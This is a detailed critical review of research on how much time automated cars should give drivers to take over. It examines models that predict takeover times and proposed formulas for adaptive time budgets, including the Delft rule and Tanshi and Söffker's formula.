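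A 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, favoured a 7-second gap between an early message, which told drivers they didn't have to act yet, and the takeover request. With this gap, drivers understood the situation, performed well and were satisfied. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to their non-driving task. This is some of the clearest evidence that drivers can get too much notice, but it does not show that a 9-second time budget is too long, because the budget starts after the gap. A 7-second gap followed by a 7-second budget would give the driver 14 seconds in all.

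For planned exits, the notice can come much earlier. Tan and Zhang list a study by Holländer and Pfleging in which drivers saw a notice 60 seconds ahead and got the request less than 10 seconds before the exit. On average, they took control 2.78 seconds after the request. In a study by Langlois and Soualmi with a single request 30 seconds ahead, the average was 5.09 seconds. The experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an early notice need not make the later request feel less urgent.

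*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared single requests with three-stage requests, which gave information, a warning and then a command. In a simulator, 32 drivers leaving a motorway looked at the road sooner and took over faster with three stages. They also trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. The improvement was largest for women and for drivers who would otherwise wait until the final command. The 2023 study of drivers' strategies also had 32 participants and used motorway exits, so the two papers may report the same experiment rather than provide independent evidence.

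The better reason for using stages is that they help drivers who would otherwise take over too late. Faster takeovers are not necessarily the goal, because a driver who takes over 40 seconds before an exit instead of 20 gives up 20 seconds of automated driving and may be no safer.

Two-stage warnings suit planned limits best. They could also help when the car receives a report of something it cannot yet confirm, such as roadworks beyond the range of its sensors, but not when a load has just fallen off the lorry ahead.

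## How well can a car predict a driver's takeover time?

Researchers can predict fairly well which conditions slow drivers down. They are much worse at predicting how long a particular driver will need to take over, which is the prediction a car needs to set an adaptive time budget.

The car must predict takeover time before it makes the request, while the driver may still be watching a film. Its sensors can detect where the driver is looking and what they are holding, but not how they will respond to the request. Before a planned takeover, such as at a motorway exit, the car can keep revising its prediction until the request is due, for example if the driver picks up a phone. If a load falls off the lorry ahead, the car has to make the request immediately, whatever takeover time it predicts.

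### What the car can measure

In their review, Liang and colleagues compare the inputs researchers have used. They judge that signs of physical readiness and visual attention can already be used in cars, because these relate directly to taking over and sensors can detect them quickly. Information about the traffic and the automation makes predictions more robust across situations. They treat heart rate and other body signals as optional, since these can be noisy and need calibrating.

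| Input | How a car could measure it | Practical in a production car? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head position | Driver-facing camera | Yes |
| Drowsiness | Eye closure and blinking | Yes, roughly |
| Hands and posture | Wheel sensor, wider cabin cameras | Contact with the wheel, yes; the rest mainly in research cars |
| Current task | Status of the built-in screen, cabin cameras | Built-in screen, yes; phones and books less reliably |
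| Traffic and road | The car's outward sensors and map | Yes |
| Driver's earlier takeovers | The car's own records | Yes, but there may be very few |
| Heart rate, skin conductance | Sensors on the body | Mostly laboratory |
| Brain activity | Electrodes on the head | Laboratory only |
| Trust, driving style, perceived workload | Questionnaire | Laboratory only |

Camera-based software can misjudge even where a driver's hands are and what they are holding. In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues trained software to recognise drivers' activities using cameras in four positions. With the best camera position for each task, it located the left hand correctly 79% of the time and the right hand 90%. It correctly identified what the left hand was holding 75% of the time, and the right 72%. It was more consistent at detecting whether a hand held anything, which may be enough to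 help predict takeover time, because much of the delay comes from putting the object down.

The software also confused looking at the speedometer with looking at the road, and no camera had the best view of both the eyes and the hands. *Driver-Net* (2025) therefore uses three cameras. One looks over the driver's shoulder to find the hands, and a side view helps when a tall or large driver blocks it. The researchers tested the system in a real Jaguar inside the University of Leeds driving simulator. A production car with one camera aimed at the driver's face would miss much of what these three cameras record.

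Another option is to estimate a general readiness score instead of a time. For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) asked people to rate how ready drivers looked in video clips and trained a model to reproduce the ratings, so its score measures how ready a driver appears. Greer and colleagues compared readiness scores with how much cars swerved or changed speed after a takeover and found only very slight correlations.

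### How researchers train and test a model

Researchers train a model on takeovers with known times so that it can predict takeover time from the inputs. Many recent models use gradient boosting, which combines a long series of small decision trees. Each tree tests a few conditions, such as whether the driver is holding a device, and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. Models that use video are usually neural networks.

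To test the model, researchers hold back some of the data and compare the model's predictions with the actual takeover times. The mean absolute error is how far the predictions are off on average, in seconds. The root mean square error is similar but gives large errors more weight. Whether an error of one second is good depends on how much takeover times vary, so researchers also report R², the share of the variation that the model explains. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average every time, and an R² of 1 means every prediction is exact.

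The result also depends on which data the researchers hold back for testing. If they hold back takeovers at random, most drivers will appear in both the training and the test data, and the model may do well partly because it was trained on the same drivers. That is a fair test for a car that has already recorded several of its owner's takeovers. For a hire car with a new driver, the researchers would have to hold back all of the test drivers' takeovers.

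### Predictions for groups

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) used the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected. It excluded one mean takeover time, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier and trained gradient-boosted trees on the other 519. The model predicted best with seven of its 18 possible inputs: urgency, the time budget, participants' mean age, whether they were holding a device, whether the request was visual, simulator realism and other traffic.

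The model's root mean square error was 0.81 seconds, its mean absolute error was 0.51 seconds, and its R², adjusted for the number of inputs, was 0.57. Ordinary linear regression, a simpler method, had a root mean square error of 0.89 seconds on the same data, only 0.08 seconds higher.

Ayoub and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the 519 means into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. Each study supplied about four means, and the paper describes no step to keep a study's means in the same part. The model could therefore learn from three conditions of an experiment and then predict the fourth. Because a mean age such as 38.5 years nearly identifies the study it came from, this overlap may explain why mean age was the third most important input, although experiments that compare age groups find no clear effect.

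Much of the model's accuracy also comes from information about the time budget. The budget and urgency, which the researchers coded largely from the budget, explain 39% of the variation in takeover time alone. A car can use this information to estimate how drivers will react to a possible budget, but not to identify which drivers need longer.

The model's error would be larger for a single driver, because people differ even under identical conditions. In the Munich traffic experiment, individual times varied around their mean with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. If a model misses the group's mean by 0.81 seconds and individuals vary around that mean by 1.1, the typical error for one driver is

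**√(0.81² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.4 seconds**

Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that collisions depend on individual takeover times. They offer the model as a baseline that a car could later adjust to its driver.

### Predictions for individual takeovers

Gold, Happee and Bengler modelled 753 individual takeovers from six simulator experiments, using the time budget, traffic density, practice, the car's lane and the driver's age as inputs. According to Ayoub and colleagues, the root mean square error was 0.81 seconds and the adjusted R² was 0.43. The error is the same as for group means, but individual times are harder to predict, and these drivers faced a much narrower range of situations. The model was also off by 0.1 to 0.7 seconds on data from five further studies, a useful test because the participants were different.

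Later models use more inputs. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes several. Chen and colleagues (2024) used gradient-boosted trees with 18 inputs, covering the driver's traits, the surroundings and how well the driver understood the situation. Liu and colleagues (2025) combined boosted trees with a neural network and used 15 inputs, with an average of 27 data points for each. The paper gives no prediction error for either model, so it doesn't show whether the additional inputs help.

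Yoon and colleagues predicted takeover times from the physical, visual and mental demands of the non-driving task. Their predictions were generally too short, so a budget based on them would leave drivers less time than planned.

Some researchers predict a category instead of a number of seconds. Pakdamanian and colleagues' *DeepTake* (2020) combines survey answers, vehicle data, the current task and body signals, all from a simulator. Liang and colleagues report that it sorted takeovers into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds with 93% accuracy. However, these categories are too broad to set a time budget precisely. Drivers who need 3.1 and 6.9 seconds fall into the same category, but a 7-second budget leaves the first almost 4 seconds to spare and the second a tenth of a second. Accuracy can also be high if most takeovers fall into one category.

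#### Video from a real car

*Predicting Take-over Time for Autonomous Driving with Real-World Data* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021) uses video of 89 people making 1,375 takeovers in a Tesla. The researchers' neural network predicted takeover time from the two seconds of video before the request, so it could update its prediction continuously as the driver moved. Its mean absolute error on the test data was 0.91 seconds. Information about the driver's hands improved the predictions most, and additional training data made little difference.

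This model comes closest to what a car would need, since it works from cameras and makes its prediction before the takeover request. But it predicts when the driver will have their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and a foot at the pedals, not when they will first deliberately steer or brake.

The test conditions were also unusual. Greer and colleagues explain that the Tesla drove at 30 mph on a test track in Iowa, without surrounding traffic, and that the automation switched off at the moment of the request. Because nobody was then steering, drivers had a strong reason to hurry. A driver who has a minute before a motorway exit has no such reason, and the model's training data include no takeovers that long.

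### Spare capacity

Liang and colleagues tried to predict takeover time from how the driver experiences the takeover. After each takeover in the Delft experiment, drivers rated eight statements from 1 to 5, three about how demanding they found the situation and five about how capable they felt. The researchers defined perceived spare capacity as the average capability score minus the average demand score.

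The researchers also recorded 13 characteristics of each driver, including age, yearly mileage, trust in the automation and a tendency to be anxious or angry during takeovers. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 479 takeovers.

| Inputs | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 characteristics | 1.30 s | 1.00 s | 0.01 |
| Spare capacity | 1.22 s | 0.94 s | 0.13 |
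| Both | 1.21 s | 0.94 s | 0.14 |

Spare capacity predicted takeover time significantly better than the 13 characteristics, and adding the characteristics did not significantly improve the prediction. But even with spare capacity, the model left 87% of the variation in takeover time unexplained. Predicting the average for everyone would have given an error of about 1.3 seconds, and knowing a driver's spare capacity reduced that error by less than a tenth of a second.

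Liang and colleagues nevertheless call spare capacity a strong predictor, and Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis, credits it with "substantial predictive power". The case for this rests largely on a correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time, which follows the line

**average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity**

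The correlation is so high because it uses the *average* takeover time at each level of spare capacity. A car has to predict individual takeovers, and averaging removes most of the differences between them. Drivers with one point less spare capacity take about a third of a second longer on average, but the model's predictions for a single takeover are off by 0.94 seconds on average.

Even the 0.13 may be too high, because the spare-capacity score partly records the takeover time it is supposed to predict. Drivers rated the statement "I responded to the takeover request promptly" and another saying that the time left to take over was short. With a fixed budget, a slow driver has less time left.

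The 13 characteristics explained almost none of the variation in takeover time, which is surprising for a different reason. The researchers tested the model on a random 20% of the takeovers and describe no split by driver, so it could have learned which drivers were slow and used that to predict their takeovers in the test data. Gold had found that differences between drivers were a major source of variation. Perhaps the Delft drivers differed less from one another than each did from one takeover to the next, or perhaps nine takeovers each were too few to learn from.

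#### Measuring it without a questionnaire

A car can't use a questionnaire that the driver fills in after the takeover, so it would need a substitute that it can measure beforehand. Liang and colleagues suggest eye movements, heart rate and brain activity, but they have not yet tested whether any of these can replace the questionnaire.

Gaze is the most practical candidate because a driver-facing camera can already track it. But if the driver is watching a film before the request, the camera can't measure how well they will cope with traffic they have not looked at yet, and their spare capacity depends on that.

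The car could instead estimate spare capacity from the circumstances. Liang and colleagues predicted it from traffic density, the memory task and the 13 characteristics, with an R² of 0.39. Traffic density was the most important input, followed by an anxious takeover style and trust in the automation. A car can count the vehicles around it, but the researchers measured anxiety with another questionnaire after the experiment, which included statements such as "I felt nervous when I was taking over car control."

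Even if a car could collect all of these inputs, they would account for 39% of the variation in spare capacity, which accounts for 13% of the variation in takeover time. If the part they capture is as informative about takeover time as the rest, the inputs would account for about 5% of the variation in takeover time. Using traffic density directly would probably work better.

### New drivers and slow drivers

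Rangesh and colleagues don't say whether the people in their test data also appear in the training data. If they do, the error could be larger than 0.91 seconds for a new driver. Greer and colleagues did test their gaze and hand software on new people, by training it on eight of nine people and testing it on the ninth. This supports the claim that a camera can recognise a stranger's posture, but it doesn't show that a car can predict a stranger's takeover time.

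A car could use its owner's past takeovers to predict how long the next one will take, but it would collect that data slowly. A driver who receives two takeover requests a year would need more than four years to make as many takeovers as each driver made in one session at Delft.

Slow responses are harder to predict than fast ones. When Ayoub and colleagues included only conditions with a mean takeover time of up to 2 seconds, their model's root mean square error was 0.27 seconds. The error rose to 0.64 seconds when they included means of up to 6 seconds, and to 0.81 seconds when they included all conditions. Only 11 of the 519 means were above 6 seconds, so the model had few examples of very slow responses to learn from.

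More data would not fully solve this. Unusually slow drivers can't be reliably identified in advance, so a model that minimises its average error predicts times for them that are too close to the average. With an R² of 0.5, drivers who take 3 seconds longer than average get predictions that are, on average, only 1.5 seconds above it. With an R² of 0.13, the predictions are only 0.4 seconds above it. The model therefore underestimates takeover times most for the drivers who most need a longer budget.

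The slowest drivers, including those who never respond, may also be missing from the data. Ayoub and colleagues warn that their model may not suit a driver who has been asleep. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) points to a related weakness in models of what drivers do just after a handover. Most learn from a fixed set of data and do not adjust as the driver responds, so they can fail when someone reacts unusually.

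### What a prediction is worth

A better prediction lets the car add a smaller margin for error. Suppose takeover times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Without a prediction, a car that wants to cover 99% of drivers has to allow 2.33 standard deviations, or about 3.5 seconds, above the mean. With a prediction, it only has to cover the variation that the model leaves unexplained:

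**margin for 99% = 2.33 × 1.5 × √(1 − R²)**

| Variation explained (R²) | Margin above the prediction | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prediction) | 3.5 s | – |
| 0.13, as with spare capacity | 3.3 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.43, as in Gold, Happee and Bengler's model | 2.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.50 | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.80 | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |

A model that explains half the variation therefore cuts the margin by one second on average. It would have to explain 75% of the variation to halve the margin. Part of the 43% explained by Gold, Happee and Bengler's model is also due to the time budget, which an adaptive car sets itself.

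Drivers differ widely from the average. If the mean takeover time is 3 seconds, a car without predictions has to allow everyone 6.5 seconds to take over, plus time for the manoeuvre. With a model that explains half the variation in takeover time, a driver predicted to take 2 seconds gets 4.5 seconds, and one predicted to take 5 seconds gets 7.5. About one driver in six gets more than the fixed 6.5 seconds.

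Real takeover times are right-skewed, so the fixed margin of 3.5 seconds is too small. The lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, also has a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. But covering 99% of its takeovers requires a time budget of 8.0 seconds, about 5.2 seconds above the mean. The 3.5-second margin would be too short for about 3% of takeovers instead of 1%.

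In this case, a model that explains half the variation in the logarithms of the times reduces the average allowance from 8.0 to 6.1 seconds, nearly twice the reduction under the bell curve. But the margin now grows with the predicted time. A driver with a predicted median of 2 seconds needs an allowance of 4.6 seconds, and one with a predicted median of 5 seconds needs 11.4 seconds.

Researchers could also train a model to predict the 99th percentile directly, much as Dinparastdjadid estimated the 85th, instead of predicting an average and adding a margin. Either method would need far more data to check. The Delft test set contained about 96 takeovers, so a correct 99% margin would be too short for about one of them. Finding none or three such takeovers would be weak evidence of whether the margin was right.

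## How is an adaptive budget calculated, and has it been shown to work?

Most proposals for an adaptive budget add an allowance to a predicted takeover time. They differ most in the size of the allowance, which ranges from about one second to more than six. Few have been properly tested. None of the tests described below compares an adaptive budget with a fixed one of the same average length, so they can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having more time.

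### From driver availability to a budget

Marberger and colleagues supplied the basic idea in 2017. As Liang and colleagues describe it, they measured a driver's availability by comparing the time budget with the time a safe takeover needs:

**driver availability = time budget − (takeover time + manoeuvre time)**

The driver in the film example, who takes over in 3 seconds and changes lanes in 2.5, has 1.5 seconds to spare with a 7-second budget but would be half a second short with 5. A designer can also choose the spare time in advance and turn the equation round:

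**time budget = takeover time + manoeuvre time + chosen spare time**

Someone still has to decide how much spare time an adaptive budget should leave. If the designer always wants 1.5 seconds to spare, a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over gets 9 seconds instead of 7.

### Fitting the budget to distraction and fatigue

In *Drivers’ visual-distracted take-over performance model and its application on adaptive adjustment*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2021) estimated distraction from the share of time a driver's face pointed towards the distracting task, which an ordinary cabin camera could measure. From a series of simulator experiments, they built a regression that links this share to the time budget and the takeover buffer. The car measures the distraction, sets a target buffer, and solves the regression equation for the time budget.

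The regression explains about 75% of the variation, which looks far better than the predictions of individual takeover times in other studies. Much of that may be arithmetic, because the buffer is the budget minus the takeover time, so a longer budget produces a longer buffer whatever the driver is doing. If budgets had a standard deviation of 2 seconds, takeover times had one of 1.2 seconds, and the two were uncorrelated, the budget alone would explain 74% of the variation in the buffer. We therefore can't tell from the 75% how much the direction of the face adds to the prediction.

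The same group later added fatigue and traffic to the model and tested it on drivers with target buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues reported in 2025 that drivers completed every takeover successfully and liked the 4-second buffer best. In their later review of the experiment, they instead described 4 seconds as the shortest buffer that kept collisions within a preset limit.

If nobody crashed with a 3-second buffer, then 3 seconds also met any limit on observed collisions, so these accounts fit together only if the limit applied to *estimated* crash risk. That is quite possible, because Li and colleagues had earlier modelled how the chance of a crash falls as the buffer grows, and their distraction paper includes an algorithm for setting a minimum buffer. Four seconds is therefore more likely to be a calculated minimum, which drivers may also have preferred. A designer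 should add a margin to a minimum to allow for prediction errors, whereas a preferred value would already be the target.

Other recommended buffers are longer. Liang and colleagues reviewed ten earlier studies and subtracted each study's typical takeover time from its recommended budget. The average buffer was 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Excluding one study that recommended a 15-second budget lowers the average buffer to about 5.3 seconds. Most of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, so the average also partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test.

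### Working backwards from 7 seconds

In 2022, Tanshi and Söffker proposed a similar sum:

**time budget = mean takeover time ± standard deviation + manoeuvre time**

Because of the plus-or-minus sign, the formula does not specify a single budget. Adding one standard deviation gives roughly five in six drivers enough time if takeover times follow a bell curve, while subtracting it gives most drivers less time than they need.

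Tanshi and Söffker tested 70 drivers aged 19 to 41 in a selection of eight simulated situations, always with a 7-second budget, and judged that 7 seconds suited three of the situations. They then calculated the manoeuvre time by subtracting the mean takeover time from 7 seconds, rather than measuring it separately.

| Situation | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) | Remainder of the 7 s |
|---|---|---|
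| Stopped car ahead at 130 km/h | 3.15 s (0.89) | 3.85 s |
| Motorway exit at 100 km/h | 3.99 s (1.61) | 3.01 s |
| Right turn at a junction at 80 km/h | 3.28 s (1.68) | 3.72 s |

The two columns necessarily add up to 7 seconds each time, so getting the same total doesn't test the formula. Tanshi and Söffker note that a lane change in ordinary driving takes about 2.5 seconds. With that figure, the budget for the stopped car would be about 5.7 seconds, or 6.5 with one standard deviation added.

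Tanshi and Söffker's conclusion that 7 seconds was too long in easier situations has a similar weakness. They reasoned that drivers who performed worse in an easy situation than in a hard one must have dawdled. They also blamed late responses for the three crashes, which all happened on a driver's first drive and in situations they considered less complex. But since every driver had 7 seconds, the experiment couldn't show whether any of them would have done better with 5.

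### A test in which shorter budgets did worse

*A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* reports an experiment in which Tanshi and Söffker shortened the budget. They divided 83 young drivers into three groups. One group always had 7 seconds. The other two had budgets that depended on the situation and on whether the driver had already made a takeover, and one of these groups also saw a picture showing where the hazard was.

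The researchers set the variable budgets by rounding average takeover times from their earlier experiment to the nearest second and adding 1 or 2 seconds for the manoeuvre.

| Situation | Fixed budget | Variable budget, first drive | Variable budget, later drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead at 130 km/h | 7 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| Motorway exit at 50 km/h | 7 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Right turn at a junction at 80 km/h | 7 s | 5 s | 4 s |

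All nine crashes happened in the groups with variable budgets. More than 60% of the drivers in those groups failed to make the right turn, compared with fewer than 5% in the fixed-budget group.

The failed turns occurred because the budget, an average takeover time plus a second or two, left too little time to brake. A car that slows from 80 to 20 km/h at 4 m/s² covers about 58 m, so the driver would have to start braking within about 1.4 seconds with a 4-second budget, or about 2.4 seconds with a 5-second budget. Drivers with variable budgets took more than 3.5 seconds on average.

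The effect on crashes is less clear. Eight of the nine crashes involved the stopped car, and six of those eight happened on a driver's first drive, with a 6-second budget. If the groups were equal in size, about nine drivers in each met the stopped car first. Five drivers crashed in the group with 6 seconds and no picture, one in the group with 6 seconds and the picture, and none in the group with 7 seconds. With so few drivers, chance could account for some of the difference between 6 and 7 seconds. Only two drivers hit the stopped car on later drives, even though the budget had dropped to 4 seconds, so practice seems to have helped more than the two extra seconds did.

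The group with the picture took over more slowly than the group without it, but had two crashes instead of seven. The picture would have counted as a failure under a rule that scored faster takeovers as better.

This test compared variable budgets with a fixed one, and the fixed budget performed better. But every variable budget was shorter than the fixed one, and none depended on the individual driver. The result shows that these particular budgets were too short. It also does not support shortening the budget in easy situations. Tanshi and Söffker had earlier judged 7 seconds too long for situations including the motorway exit at 50 km/h. Cutting the budget there to 4 or 5 seconds produced no clear improvement, and drivers accelerated harder and strayed further from the lane centre, although taking the exit may have caused that.

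#### The formula that followed

After the experiment, Tanshi and Söffker treated 7 seconds as enough for the stopped car and the right turn, even for the slowest and least experienced drivers they had studied. They then proposed a formula that adds up the following terms:

| Term | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the request | About 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the driver |
| Driving experience | 2 for up to 30 km a week, 1.5 for up to 100, 1 for up to 200 |
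| Other road users | 1.9 each |
| Junctions | 0.2 each |
| Closing speed | 0.25 up to 50 km/h, 0.5 up to 80, 1 up to 130 |
| Device in the hand | 2.73 |
| Second or later takeover | −0.4 |

Suppose a driver drives 80 km a week, notices the request in 0.2 seconds and has nothing in their hands. The car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 130 km/h, with another car in the next lane. The budget is 0.2 + 1.5 + 3.8 + 1 = 6.5 seconds. If the same driver is holding a phone and the vehicle ahead is moving at 50 km/h, the budget rises to 8.7 seconds.

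The 1.9 seconds for each road user is derived from the assumed starting budget of 7 seconds. For the stopped car, the slowest driver needs 0.3 seconds to notice the request, 2 for inexperience and 1 for the closing speed. That leaves 3.7 seconds for two other vehicles, or about 1.9 each. Tanshi and Söffker calculated the figure for junctions the same way, using the right turn. The coefficients therefore depend on the starting budget, and with 9 seconds each road user would count for 2.85.

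Tanshi and Söffker made a mistake in calculating one term, how much less time drivers need after their first takeover. They multiplied 7 seconds by an effect size of 0.053, but that effect size is the share of variation in takeover times associated with the order of the drives. Multiplying it by a budget does not give the reduction in seconds. The result, 0.4, is well below the improvement of about one second that Zhang and colleagues found across earlier experiments.

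The formula also adapts to the driver less than its inputs suggest. Differences in noticing the request change the budget by about a tenth of a second and differences in experience change it by at most one second, while one more car nearby changes it by almost two seconds.

The shortest budgets are the most worrying. The formula gives an experienced user of the system 1.75 seconds for a motorway exit at 50 km/h. In the experiment, the three groups took between 2.6 and 4.0 seconds on average to take over at that exit, so a typical driver would not yet have taken over when the budget ran out. Nobody has tested drivers with the budgets that the finished formula produces.

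### Reusing earlier takeovers

*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using case-based reasoning instead of a formula for takeover time. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and copying its solution. In this method, each case is an earlier takeover, stored with its time budget and outcome.

When the car needs to make a request, it compares the present situation with the stored ones. The comparison covers the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in the automation, what they have been doing and for how long, the traffic, and the reason for the request. A difference in age counts in proportion to its size, while any difference in activity counts as a complete mismatch. The car averages these differences, giving more weight to the important factors. It then picks the case with the best takeover from those that are similar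 enough, and reuses that case's time budget.

Afterwards the car checks the result. If the driver was too slow, braked too hard or came too close to a collision, it revises the budget before storing the new case:

**revised budget = budget given + (new takeover time − takeover time in the old case)**

Suppose the car copies an 8-second budget from a case in which the driver took over after 3 seconds. If the new driver takes 5 seconds and brakes too hard, the car stores a budget of 10 seconds, which is a sensible correction. But if the new driver grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves dangerously, the formula stores a budget of 7 seconds, so the next similar driver gets less time because this one rushed.

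This is because the formula corrects only the prediction. The old driver's buffer was 5 seconds (8 minus 3), and it is still 5 seconds in both revised budgets (10 minus 5 and 7 minus 2). Even if 5 seconds was too short, the formula would not lengthen it. The car would need to find another stored case with a longer buffer.

When no earlier case is similar enough, the car uses a default of 4 seconds. Mostafavi and colleagues call this conservative and cite the UN regulation, but the 4 seconds in that regulation is the deadline for strengthening the warning, not a time budget. The proposal would therefore give one of the shortest budgets to the driver for whom the car has the least relevant data. A longer default would easily fix this. An advantage of the method is that an engineer can look up which earlier takeover a budget came from. Simulations and experiments to test the method are under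 way.

### The Delft rule

The most detailed rule comes from the 2025 Delft experiment, which used a fixed 7-second budget. It is also the only rule here that starts from how much time drivers wanted. After each takeover, drivers used a slider from −10 to +10 seconds to show how much less or more time they would have liked to complete the manoeuvre safely and comfortably.

Liang and colleagues added each answer to 7 to get the driver's preferred budget, then subtracted that driver's takeover time to get the preferred buffer. They grouped the takeovers by takeover time. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds in the groups that took 1 or 2 seconds, and 5.30 seconds in the groups that took 3 to 7. Within each of these ranges, the groups did not differ significantly. The rule follows directly:

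- **predicted takeover time of 3 seconds or less: budget = prediction + 6.35 seconds**
- **predicted takeover time over 3 seconds: budget = prediction + 5.30 seconds**

Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the same preferences:

**preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14**

The table compares the two.

| Predicted takeover time | Budget from the rule | Budget from the line |
|---|---|---|
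| 1.0 s | 7.35 s | 7.00 s |
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 4.0 s | 9.30 s | 9.58 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 10.44 s |

Under the rule, a driver predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets a budget almost a second shorter than one predicted to take 3.0, and the budget doesn't return to 9.35 seconds until the prediction passes 4. Liang and colleagues suggest that people who took over within 3 seconds may have acted hastily and wanted more time afterwards to recover. This could be true of completed takeovers, but it's a poor reason to give a driver less time because a prediction rose by a tenth of a second, especially when the predictions from the same experiment were off by 0.94 seconds on average. With errors of that size, predictions for a driver who really needs 3.5 seconds would often fall on either side of the 3-second threshold.

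The fitted line has no such drop and would be the better rule. With this line, the preferred buffer shrinks by 0.14 seconds for every extra second of takeover time. Its R² of 0.95 is misleading, though, because Liang and colleagues fitted it to group medians, and individual preferences must vary much more.

#### What the preferences can and can't show

The preference data give some support for adaptation, because drivers who took longer asked for significantly longer budgets. The increase they asked for was nearly as large as the extra time they had used.

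However, drivers could use the slider to ask for more time without giving anything up, whereas a longer budget in practice means less automated driving and sometimes a needless request. Drivers tended to want more time however long their buffer was, including those who took over fastest. Since nobody crashed, their answers probably describe comfort rather than need, as Liang and colleagues say.

The recommended budgets also fall outside the range tested. Drivers at Delft had at most 7 seconds, and the longest buffers that Liang and colleagues analysed were about 6 seconds, but the rule gives quick drivers a buffer of 6.35 seconds and most drivers a budget of more than 8 seconds. People can misjudge how an unfamiliar situation would feel. A driver who asks for 10 seconds after a hectic takeover might find 10 seconds dull, or might use the extra time to finish a message.

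The results from 7-second takeovers also can't show whether an adaptive budget works, because only fast drivers had long buffers. An adaptive budget is supposed to give slow drivers long buffers, and the experiment never did that.

Drivers whose evasive manoeuvre lasted less than a second performed worse, apparently because they rushed or overreacted, so Liang and colleagues recommend allowing at least one second for it. They cite two other sources that give about 0.9 seconds, one of them a rule of thumb for following distance. This minimum is for a single lane change at 100 km/h and offers little guidance on how much extra time is useful.

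### Does the rule beat a fixed budget?

Liang and colleagues compared their rule with a fixed 7-second budget by calculating how far each was from the drivers' preferred budgets. The rule's mean absolute error was 13% lower and its root mean square error was 16% lower, and both improvements were statistically significant. They call the comparison a preliminary validation, and it is weaker than it looks for three reasons.

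The paper describes no separate test data, and it apparently used the same drivers' preferences both to derive the 6.35 and 5.30 seconds and to check them. The rule has only three adjustable numbers, so it can't have fitted the data very closely by accident, but the result is still little evidence of how well the rule would work for new drivers.

It describes no prediction step either. The rule seems to have used each driver's measured takeover time, which wouldn't be available in a real car until it was too late to set the budget.

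The fixed 7-second budget was a weak baseline for testing the adaptive one. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so almost any longer budget would have come closer to their preferences. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would be a fairer comparison.

A rough calculation shows how much these last two problems could matter. It assumes that takeover times average 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and that the straight line describes individual drivers as well as group medians. The average preferred budget is then 8.3 seconds. To reproduce the reported 16% improvement, preferred budgets must have a standard deviation of about 2.9 seconds.

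| Budget | Root mean square error, compared with a fixed 7 s |
|---|---|
| Fixed 8.3 s | 9% lower |
| Adaptive, takeover time predicted | 10% lower |
| Adaptive, takeover time known exactly | 16% lower (as reported) |

The middle row uses a prediction that explains 13% of the variation in takeover time, the best result from the spare-capacity scores at Delft. On these assumptions, more than half of the reported improvement comes from giving everyone more time. With realistic predictions, adapting the budget adds about one percentage point. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but Liang and colleagues could check the main conclusion with their existing data by including a fixed 8.3-second budget in their comparison.

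Even a perfect match with preferences would not show that drivers take over more safely. For that, somebody has to give them the budgets.

#### Where the rule could apply

Liang and colleagues intend their rule for situations that aren't urgent, and the time budgets it produces are consistent with that. A car travelling at 100 km/h that first recognises an obstacle at 200 m has 7.2 seconds before reaching it. The rule requires at least 7.35 seconds for anyone who needs a second or more to take over, so the car would have to make the request immediately for practically every driver.

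A car that follows the UN regulation already has to allow more time for a planned exit. At 100 km/h, a 10-second response period followed by a stop at 4 m/s² corresponds to a budget of about 13.5 seconds. The Delft rule would exceed this only for a driver predicted to take more than 8 seconds. In such a car, the rule could extend the budget for unusually slow drivers but couldn't shorten it for others.

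### Has anyone tried an adaptive budget?

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no participant at Delft experienced an adaptive budget. Liang's doctoral thesis, defended in June 2026, ends with the same framework, and its summary mentions no trial of such a budget.

The fatigue experiment by Li's group probably comes closest to testing an adaptive budget. To leave a driver with a buffer of 4 seconds, a car has to estimate when that driver will take over and time the request accordingly. Participants with target buffers of 3 to 6 seconds therefore seem to have had budgets fitted to their own condition. But the accounts by Liang and colleagues only compare the four buffers and give no result for a fixed budget. They show that drivers can manage with fitted budgets, and perhaps which of the four buffers drivers liked.

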